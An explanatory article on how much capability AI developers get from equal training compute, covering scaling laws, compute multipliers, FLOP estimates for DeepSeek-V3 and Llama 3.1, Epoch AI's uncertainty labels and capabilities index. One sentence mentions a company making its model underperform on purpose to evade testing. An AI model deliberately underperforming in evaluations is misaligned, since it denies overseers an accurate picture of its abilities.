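# How much AI developers differ in the capability they get from the same training compute

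## What training compute measures and why it stands in for capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Developers keep most other facts about their models private, so regulators and forecasters use training compute as a rough guide to a model's capability.

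A regulator who knows only that two developers each used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a language model cannot tell whether the two models are about equally capable, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

### What the operations do

A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on the use of compute in regulation, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Performing the regulator's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take about 21,000 of these chips a week at full speed, or 2,100 of them ten weeks.

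The operations go into adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model processes a huge body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates roughly six FLOP per parameter per token.

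Post-training comes after pre-training and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at a task. Pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. That share has since been falling as developers use more compute to train models to reason.

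### From compute to loss

The case for compute as a predictor began with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it as the next token, and the loss for the text is the average over its tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, with some of their trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the basic form as:

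L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get the loss below, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls. For language models, α is small. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at about 0.05, using a version of the law without a floor. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

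Because the exponent is small, a slight difference in loss between developers corresponds to a large difference in compute. If two developers' curves have the same α of 0.05 and the same floor, but the first developer's A is 8 percent lower, the second needs about five times as much compute to reach the same loss. Researchers usually state the differences between developers as factors of compute.

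The law is also fitted to experiments, and its slope can differ between experimental regimes. Not every training run lands on the curve, either. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with different hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer chooses before a run. When they tried only 4 settings at each model size, no law was visible. It took 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were easier to tune, as the share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. The curve therefore describes what careful tuning can achieve. A developer who tunes badly gets a worse model for the same compute, though the difference is probably smaller at the model sizes that interest a regulator.

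### From loss to capability

Loss matters to a regulator only to the extent that it correlates with what a model can do. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through three correlations, all of which are imperfect: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

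The second link, from pre-training loss to capability, holds very well when models are trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues build on an earlier finding that such models have the same capabilities if they have the same pre-training loss, even when they differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. Competing developers, however, assemble their own pre-training data.

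When models are trained on different data, it may be unclear which has the lower loss. Each developer's training loss is measured on its own text, so a comparison needs a third text, and the choice of that text can decide the result. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published training runs on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. It compared how well the models answered questions on the CoQA benchmark at a given loss. RedPajama seemed to be the better training data when loss was measured on C4, but C4 seemed better when loss was measured on computer code. The paper also examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18. On the other 28, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse.

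Loss is an imperfect measure of capability partly because it averages over tokens. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that the usual loss gives every token equal weight, although some tokens matter more than others to a given ability. For example, the digit that determines the answer to a maths problem gets the same weight as a comma.

Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting benchmark scores directly against compute, without using loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 7,000 model versions, most of them with publicly downloadable parameters. Scores varied a great deal among models with similar pre-training compute, but the highest scores followed a more regular pattern. The researchers fitted a line below which 98 percent of models at a given compute should fall. At 10²⁴ FLOP,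 the line was at 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 percent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. On four of the six benchmarks, about the expected share of newer models fell below a line fitted to older ones. The upper edge of the scores in mathematics kept rising.

Compute therefore seems to be a better guide to what a good developer can achieve than to what a particular developer did achieve. Even for that purpose, it had only a moderate advantage over a flat line that ignored compute. On newer models, the compute-based line missed its intended share by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the flat line.

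### Compute multipliers and effective compute

One way to compare developers is to fix a level of capability and measure how much compute each one needs to reach it. If developer A reaches a certain benchmark score with 10²⁴ FLOP and developer B needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same score, A's compute multiplier over B is 5. The same arithmetic works for one developer at two dates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts a method that needs half of last year's compute for a fixed score as a twofold improvement.

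The multiplier converts raw compute into effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute times the efficiency gain over a reference method. With B's method as the reference, B's figure is still 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but A's becomes 2 × 10²⁵, five times as much, even though the regulator's figures for the two are equal.

A multiplier reflects algorithmic efficiency, the capability a training method yields per FLOP. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques along with better algorithms. A developer with cleaner training text can therefore have a high multiplier even if its code is ordinary.

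A multiplier also depends on the score used to calculate it. A developer can be five times as efficient as its rivals at mathematics but no more efficient at writing. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure it is based on.

The multiplier between two methods often changes with the amount of compute. It stays the same only when their curves run parallel on a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those training runs are tiny by current standards, so the figures should not be carried over to 10²⁴ FLOP, but they show why a multiplier should be quoted with the compute at which it was measured. *A Rosetta Stone for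 AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same possibility for large models, where the compute needed for a given capability might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, produces a capable model with few FLOP because much of its capability comes from the compute used to train the larger model. Counting only the small model's own training run therefore overstates the developer's efficiency. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis excludes distilled models for this reason.

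### Three meanings of "efficient"

When people call a developer efficient, they may mean that it needs fewer FLOP for the same capability, pays less per FLOP, or uses fewer chip-hours per FLOP. Only the first of these is algorithmic efficiency.

The cost of a FLOP depends on the chip's price and speed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. They stress that this affects who can afford the compute for a given capability but not how much compute it requires. At their assumed rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they call optimistic, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. Renting at half that price would halve the cost without changing the model.

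The number of chip-hours per FLOP depends on the type of chip and how busy the developer keeps it. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the A100s in the earlier example managed only half their rated speed, the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 42,000 chip-weeks instead of 21,000. Better engineering that reduces this waiting lowers the chip-hours and cost per FLOP but doesn't change the FLOP count.

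Even experts easily conflate these kinds of efficiency. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains a twofold "compute multiplier" as getting the same result on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Among the sources of such gains, he lists changes to the model's architecture, ways of running it more efficiently on the hardware, and new generations of chips. This is a sensible way to think about a company's budget, but it measures savings in money and combines all three kinds of efficiency.

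DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, came close to leading American models on some important tasks, and DeepSeek gave its training cost as about $6 million. In an essay defending limits on chip sales to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. He argued that costs fall so fast that DeepSeek's was at best in line with the trend, a conclusion in which he had both a commercial and a political interest. Even if both cost figures are right, they don't show how much of DeepSeek's saving came from needing fewer operations and how much from chips that were cheaper or kept busier. Separating the two requires counting the operations.

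### Why use a proxy, and when it works

Measuring capability directly would be better than relying on compute, and regulators should do so where they can. But testing can't begin until a model is at least partly trained, and it requires access to the model. Heim and Koessler add that it is hard for testers to prove that a model lacks an ability, and that a company could try to avoid scrutiny by making its model underperform on purpose.

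Compute avoids these problems or has them in a milder form. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the planned design and quantity of data, and has good reason to because chips are expensive. Outsiders can check it against hardware, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. It is also hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same method gets a weaker model. Epoch AI and its co-writers, who are otherwise critical of compute-based rules, accept that compute is comparable across organisations and that frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing among the biggest spenders. Lawmakers have tied duties to compute for these reasons.

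These properties make compute convenient, but it is an accurate stand-in for capability only if differences in efficiency between developers are small compared with the differences in compute being judged. If one model used k times the compute of another, it is ahead in effective compute unless the second model's developer is more than k times as efficient. No plausible efficiency advantage would overcome a thousandfold lead in compute, but a modest one could overcome a twofold lead.

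*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Taken at face value, that is a 26-fold gap between two well-known companies. Microsoft's figure may be partly due to data that stronger models generated for its Phi series, which would be another case of the distillation problem. In the same study, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. A 26-fold efficiency gap would more than cancel a tenfold lead in compute, but it would still leave a 1,321-fold lead at about 50-fold.

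A regulator can therefore use compute to separate very large training runs from small ones. But if two developers each train a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the one with the higher multiplier has the more capable model.

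## Counting the compute that went into a model

A compute multiplier compares two training runs, so it is only as accurate as the FLOP counts behind it. Analysts usually get those counts either from the size of the model and the amount of training text (an operation count) or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran (a hardware count). DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to try both.

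### Counting operations from parameters and tokens

The operation count turns Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token into a formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. If a developer goes through the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

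The six is the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used this arithmetic to compare the models of its day, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses it.

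Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a simple case because it is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta itself states the same total.

DeepSeek-V3 needs more care. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of parameters (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any work on a token, so they are the ones to count:

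6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The most common error is to use the total number of parameters in the formula instead of the number active per token. Only about one-eighteenth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are active per token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek's models. Using the total makes the count about 18 times too high, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 then appears to have taken 1.6 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, when it took less than a tenth as much.

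Even with the right parameters, the formula is an approximation. It leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. The GPT-3 paper ignored attention because it typically took less than 10 percent of the compute in the models the paper covered. But attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, as shown by the layer-by-layer formulas in *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods.

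DeepSeek-V3 probably shows this effect. After the main run, DeepSeek trained the model to handle longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. Based on the batch sizes in its report, this stage covered about 125 billion tokens, which is less than 1 percent as many as the main run, but it took 4.5 percent as many chip-hours. The omission hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, but it could for a developer that trains mostly on long texts.

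### Counting from chips and hours

The hardware count multiplies four quantities:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated peak speed that goes into training the model. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 percent for typical large runs.

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. According to the consultancy SemiAnalysis, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main run, or about 54 days on all 2,048 chips. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the H800 in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. At full speed, the chips would have performed

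(2.664 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's report gives no utilisation figure. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, the hardware-based estimate is between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the operation count of 3.3 × 10²⁴. The two would match at 35 percent.

However, DeepSeek did most of the model's matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format called FP8, and chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. In theory FP8 doubles the speed, but Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* puts the practical gain at less than twofold because developers keep some numbers in higher precision.

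Training in low precision reduces chip-hours and cost but does not change the FLOP count. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers is one operation, just like multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI makes no adjustment for the format. If low precision made the model worse, the developer would get less capability per FLOP, but DeepSeek found little sign of this. It trained two smaller models in 8-bit precision on about a trillion tokens each, and their loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

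Precision does affect the hardware count, because peak speed and utilisation must refer to the same number format. Epoch AI assumes an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for DeepSeek's chips, which implies a utilisation of about 23 percent. The 35 percent given above is for the same run, measured against a lower peak. Combining the 8-bit peak with a utilisation typical of 16-bit training, say 40 percent, would give 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 75 percent too high.

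Analysts have to assume or infer DeepSeek's utilisation, so they can't use the hardware count to confirm the operation count precisely, but they can use it to rule out large errors. For example, mistakenly using the model's total parameter count gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To perform that many operations, the chips would have had to run at more than three times their peak speed, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

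The hardware count also limits how far DeepSeek could have understated the number of tokens it trained on. Anyone can check the number of active parameters, because DeepSeek released the model, but the token count comes only from the company. If DeepSeek had used three times as many tokens in the reported chip-hours, its utilisation would have been nearly 70 percent of Epoch AI's 8-bit peak, which is implausibly high for a large run. To hide that many tokens, it would have had to understate the chip-hours as well.

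Llama 3.1 405B is a better test of whether the two methods agree, because Meta reports how fast its chips ran. When Meta used 16,384 H100s, each ran at about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41 percent of its peak. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the model. Multiplying the speed by the chip-hours gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17 percent more than the operation count. The extra hours may include later training stages and time lost to breakdowns. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone. For an earlier Meta model, Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10²³ from the operation count.

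Such checks are rarely possible. Epoch AI's database has training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models but this measure of utilisation for only 63. Epoch AI therefore prefers the operation count when it has the information to calculate it.

### What the count leaves out

The counts above cover one successful training run. They omit the compute used for earlier experiments, for failed runs, and for generating training data with other models.

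Experiments are probably the largest omission. To decide how big Llama 3.1 405B should be, Meta trained a series of small models with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. The top of that range is a tiny fraction of the final run's compute, but a company runs many experiments, and some are much larger. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), after an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says both companies spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

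A developer's efficiency depends on whether its experiments are counted. A company can use a lot of compute on experiments, find a better method, and then train a strong model with few FLOP. The method does give the final run a real multiplier, but finding it also took compute. Counting only the final run is right for predicting what a given training run will produce, while an estimate of what a company needs in order to compete should include the experiments too.

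Failed runs don't appear in an operation count either, because the formula includes only the tokens used to train the finished model. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved version during DeepSeek-V3's main run, so this omission is probably small for that run, but the statement doesn't cover failures in earlier projects.

Generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, also takes compute, and larger models use more of it. Each token requires only a forward pass, which takes about two FLOP per active parameter, compared with about six in training. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-V3's main run took. None of this would appear in the compute count for the model trained on those tokens. Developers also use models to select training text. Meta used Llama 2 to rate the quality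 of web pages, then trained smaller models on those ratings to filter the rest.

When a model learns from another through distillation, the count could also include the compute used to train the teacher model. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to DeepSeek-V3 from a model in its R1 series. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2 percent of the reported total, but that figure excludes the training of the R1 model. It is unclear how much of a teacher's compute to add, since adding all of it to every model that learned from the teacher would count the same operations many times.

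The 5,000 chip-hours include reinforcement learning, which the operation count above omits because it covers only pre-training tokens. The difference is negligible for DeepSeek-V3 but can be much bigger for a model trained mainly to reason.

An analyst comparing two developers must include the same items for both. Official figures may cover different items than research databases do. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) explains what to count for the AI Act, and the trade publication PPC Land reports that providers must include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A model's total under the Act can therefore be higher than its pre-training compute.

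### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's published cost of $5.576 million has the same gaps. DeepSeek added up 2.788 million chip-hours for the main run, the long-text stage and post-training, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. It states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries, since it covers only chip rental.

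The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to rent chips and repeat the final training run once, knowing exactly what to do. It is not an estimate of what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, estimates that DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, roughly 25 times as many as the final run used. DeepSeek shares those chips with High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, which also uses them for trading. Even so, the $5.6 million is not comparable to another company's whole research budget.

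### How sure the estimates are

Epoch AI labels each record in its database by how certain the estimate is. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 30. These are 90 percent intervals, so Epoch AI expects about one value in ten to fall outside them.

An estimate's label depends mostly on what the developer has published. The estimate is "confident" if the developer reports the compute, or everything needed to calculate it. It is still "confident" if only the utilisation is missing, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. A missing number format can lower the label to "likely", because the format can change the result fourfold. If the analyst has to guess both the training time and the hardware, the estimate is usually "speculative".

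Epoch AI's table of models contains examples of all three:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | Range implied by the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ |

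On these figures, xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5. That ratio is not a reliable measure of the two companies' relative efficiency, because the ranges overlap so much that even the order is uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in four chance that GPT-5 took more compute. For DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers published the necessary details, the same calculation with confident estimates gives a less than 1 percent chance that the order is wrong.

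A well-known comparison between DeepSeek and OpenAI has the same weakness. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, which suggests a tenfold gap. But Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", and it assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

The labels involve some judgement. Epoch AI's guide to its methods gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. But Epoch's table of models labels GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP "likely".

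### Closed models in 2026

Epoch AI's table gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark, and there seems to be no reliable public figure elsewhere for any closed frontier model of 2026. The table puts "likely" beside GPT-5.5, but that label applies only to values that Epoch AI has filled in, and the model's compute is blank.

When a model's training compute is unknown, it can be estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models with known compute, fits a curve of score against compute on each benchmark, and finds the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. For leading models of 2024, it used only comparison models that were about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better.

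Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can't help measure differences in efficiency, because they assume that the developer is about as efficient as those whose models were used to fit the curve. If a developer reached the same scores with a fifth of the compute, the method would overstate its compute fivefold and make its efficiency look average. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute.

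Outsiders can't calculate compute multipliers for the developers of the most capable models without a FLOP count from some other source. GPT-5.5 scores higher on Epoch AI's combined measure of capability than Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for which Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI may have used far more compute, better methods, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the scores alone. Comparisons that separate the effect of compute from that of methods have to rely mostly on open models and the few older closed models with usable compute estimates.

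## Comparing models trained with similar compute

Comparing what models trained with about the same compute can do is the simplest way to see whether developers differ in efficiency. Between July and December 2025, five developers released eight open models that were each trained with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and have enough benchmark results to compare. The models were tested on different sets of benchmarks, so their results need to be put on a common scale.

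### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of capability that combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It rests on a formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* writes as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. As capability increases, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic function. The approach comes from educational testing, where researchers needed to compare students who had taken different exams.

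A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with a model's ECI. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25 percent on ARC-AGI and 39 percent on WeirdML, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72 and 59 percent. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply when their ECIs are near 145.4, but it is of little use for measuring models far from that level because they all score close to 0 or 100 percent.

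Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best fit the whole table of scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if a third model shares a benchmark with each of them. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimation uses no information about compute, release date or developer. If the scale already assumed that more compute meant more capability, using it to measure efficiency would be circular.

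The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 50 points to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, so a model at 143 is not "10 percent better" than one at 130.

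A single capability score also doesn't show whether a model is stronger in some fields than in others. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that includes images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore re-estimates each model's capability from benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering.

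### What the intervals mean

Epoch AI publishes an interval with each ECI score. Under the current method, the model's capability has a 90 percent probability of being inside the interval if the logistic formula and the choice of benchmarks are sound. The interval is wide when a model has few results or when its results are inconsistent. It doesn't account for the possibility that the benchmarks are a poor guide to what people want from a model.

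The current method gives the two anchor models no interval, because it defines every other score relative to them. Epoch AI's table of scores and training compute, which runs to May 2026, seems to predate this method, since it gives GPT-5, one of the anchors, an interval of 146.4 to 157.6. Part of the uncertainty in that table would probably move many models' scores up or down together. Two models' intervals can then overlap even when there is fairly strong evidence that one is better. The table doesn't show how the errors are related. The ranges below are calculated as if the errors were independent, which probably makes the gaps look somewhat less certain than they are.

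Scores also change between editions as Epoch AI adds results. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5 mini a score of 142.0 at its medium reasoning setting, while the later table lists 145.6 for every setting. The difference may partly reflect a change in how Epoch AI combines the settings. All the scores in a comparison should come from the same edition.

### How training for benchmarks distorts the scores

Developers can train a model on material that resembles the questions in popular benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch AI warns that the index overestimates such models, and cites some evidence that developers of open models target benchmarks more aggressively than others. If so, the gap between open and closed models is larger than the index shows, and open developers look more efficient than they are.

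Suppose that targeted training raises a model's score on every benchmark from 50 to 60 percent without making it more capable in general. The logistic formula would then overstate its capability by ln(0.6/0.4)/α, or 0.405 divided by the slope. This would add between 1.9 ECI points, if all the benchmarks were as steep as ARC-AGI, and 5.1, if they were all as shallow as WeirdML. Targeting only a few of the benchmarks would usually have a smaller effect.

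Developers can also report selectively, publishing only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the effect of this by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores. This does little about targeted training, since a model trained for a test will do well no matter who administers the test.

### Eight models at the same compute

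These are the eight models from the second half of 2025, with compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Model | Developer | Release | Compute | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Alibaba | July | 4.8 | 139.1 | 136.0–144.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August | 4.9 | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September | 4.4 | 141.4 | 133.0–147.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December | 4.4 | 144.6 | 141.6–150.5 |
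| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | September | 4.2 | 145.2 | 141.8–151.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November | 4.2 | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July | 4.8 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December | 4.2 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |

All eight intervals contain the scores from 143.3 to 144.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 5.7 points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the intervals are so wide that the order of the two is uncertain.

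The widest gap between two models with the same estimated compute is between two versions of Qwen3-235B, which are also the same size and which Alibaba released in July 2025. The Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 6.7 points higher than the Instruct version, which doesn't. The other six models all have a reasoning mode, so comparing any of them with the Instruct version would confuse a developer's efficiency with the effect of reasoning.

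Without the Instruct version, the table has seven models from five developers, and their scores span less than six points. The table probably understates how much developers in general differ, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be near the frontier. A developer that used 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and got a poor model is less likely to have a score.

Two models from April 2025 differ much more. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained with 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an ECI of 130.6, with an interval of 127.3 to 135.5. The first version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was trained with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an ECI of 139.7, with an interval of 136.0 to 145.2. The intervals don't overlap, even though Alibaba used only 17 percent more compute.

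Unlike Scout, the April version of Qwen3 can reason at length, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them. In late March 2025, 12 days before Meta released Scout, DeepSeek released an update of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model either. It scored 137.2 and had taken 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than Scout.

### Turning a score gap into a compute multiplier

To work out how much more compute Meta would have needed to close Qwen3's 9.1-point lead over Scout, an analyst needs to know how many ECI points a developer gains from ten times as much compute when nothing else changes.

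The best way to measure how training compute affects capability is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. A slope fitted across all developers would be misleading. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP, but that newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same amount. If the largest training runs also tend to be recent, the slope includes some of the gains from better methods.

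With a slope from one family, the multiplier of developer A over developer B is:

M = (F_B / F_A) × 10^((ECI_A − ECI_B) / s)

F is each model's training compute, and s is the ECI points gained per tenfold increase in compute. The power of ten is the factor by which B's compute would have to increase for B to match A's score. The fraction adjusts for any difference in the compute the two models actually used.

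Meta's Llama 3.1 family provides one estimate of s. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an ECI of 115.5. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has an ECI of 129.1. The gain is 13.5 points for 32 times the compute. Since 32 is about 10^1.5, s is 13.5 / 1.5, or 9.0 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Qwen3 scored 9.1 points higher than Scout. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 9.0 points, Meta would have needed about 10.3 times Scout's compute (10^(9.1/9.0)) to reach Qwen3's score with the methods it used for Scout. Alibaba used slightly more compute than Meta, by a ratio of 4.8 to 4.1, so this is about 8.8 times what Alibaba used.

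The answer depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

| Source of the slope | ECI points per tenfold compute | Multiplier of Qwen3-235B (April) over Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 15.4 | 3.4 |
| *Rosetta Stone* average | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9B to 27B | 4.3 | about 110 |

A flatter slope gives a larger multiplier, because each point of the gap then takes more compute to close. The slope is in the denominator of the exponent, so halving it doubles the exponent and squares the power of ten.

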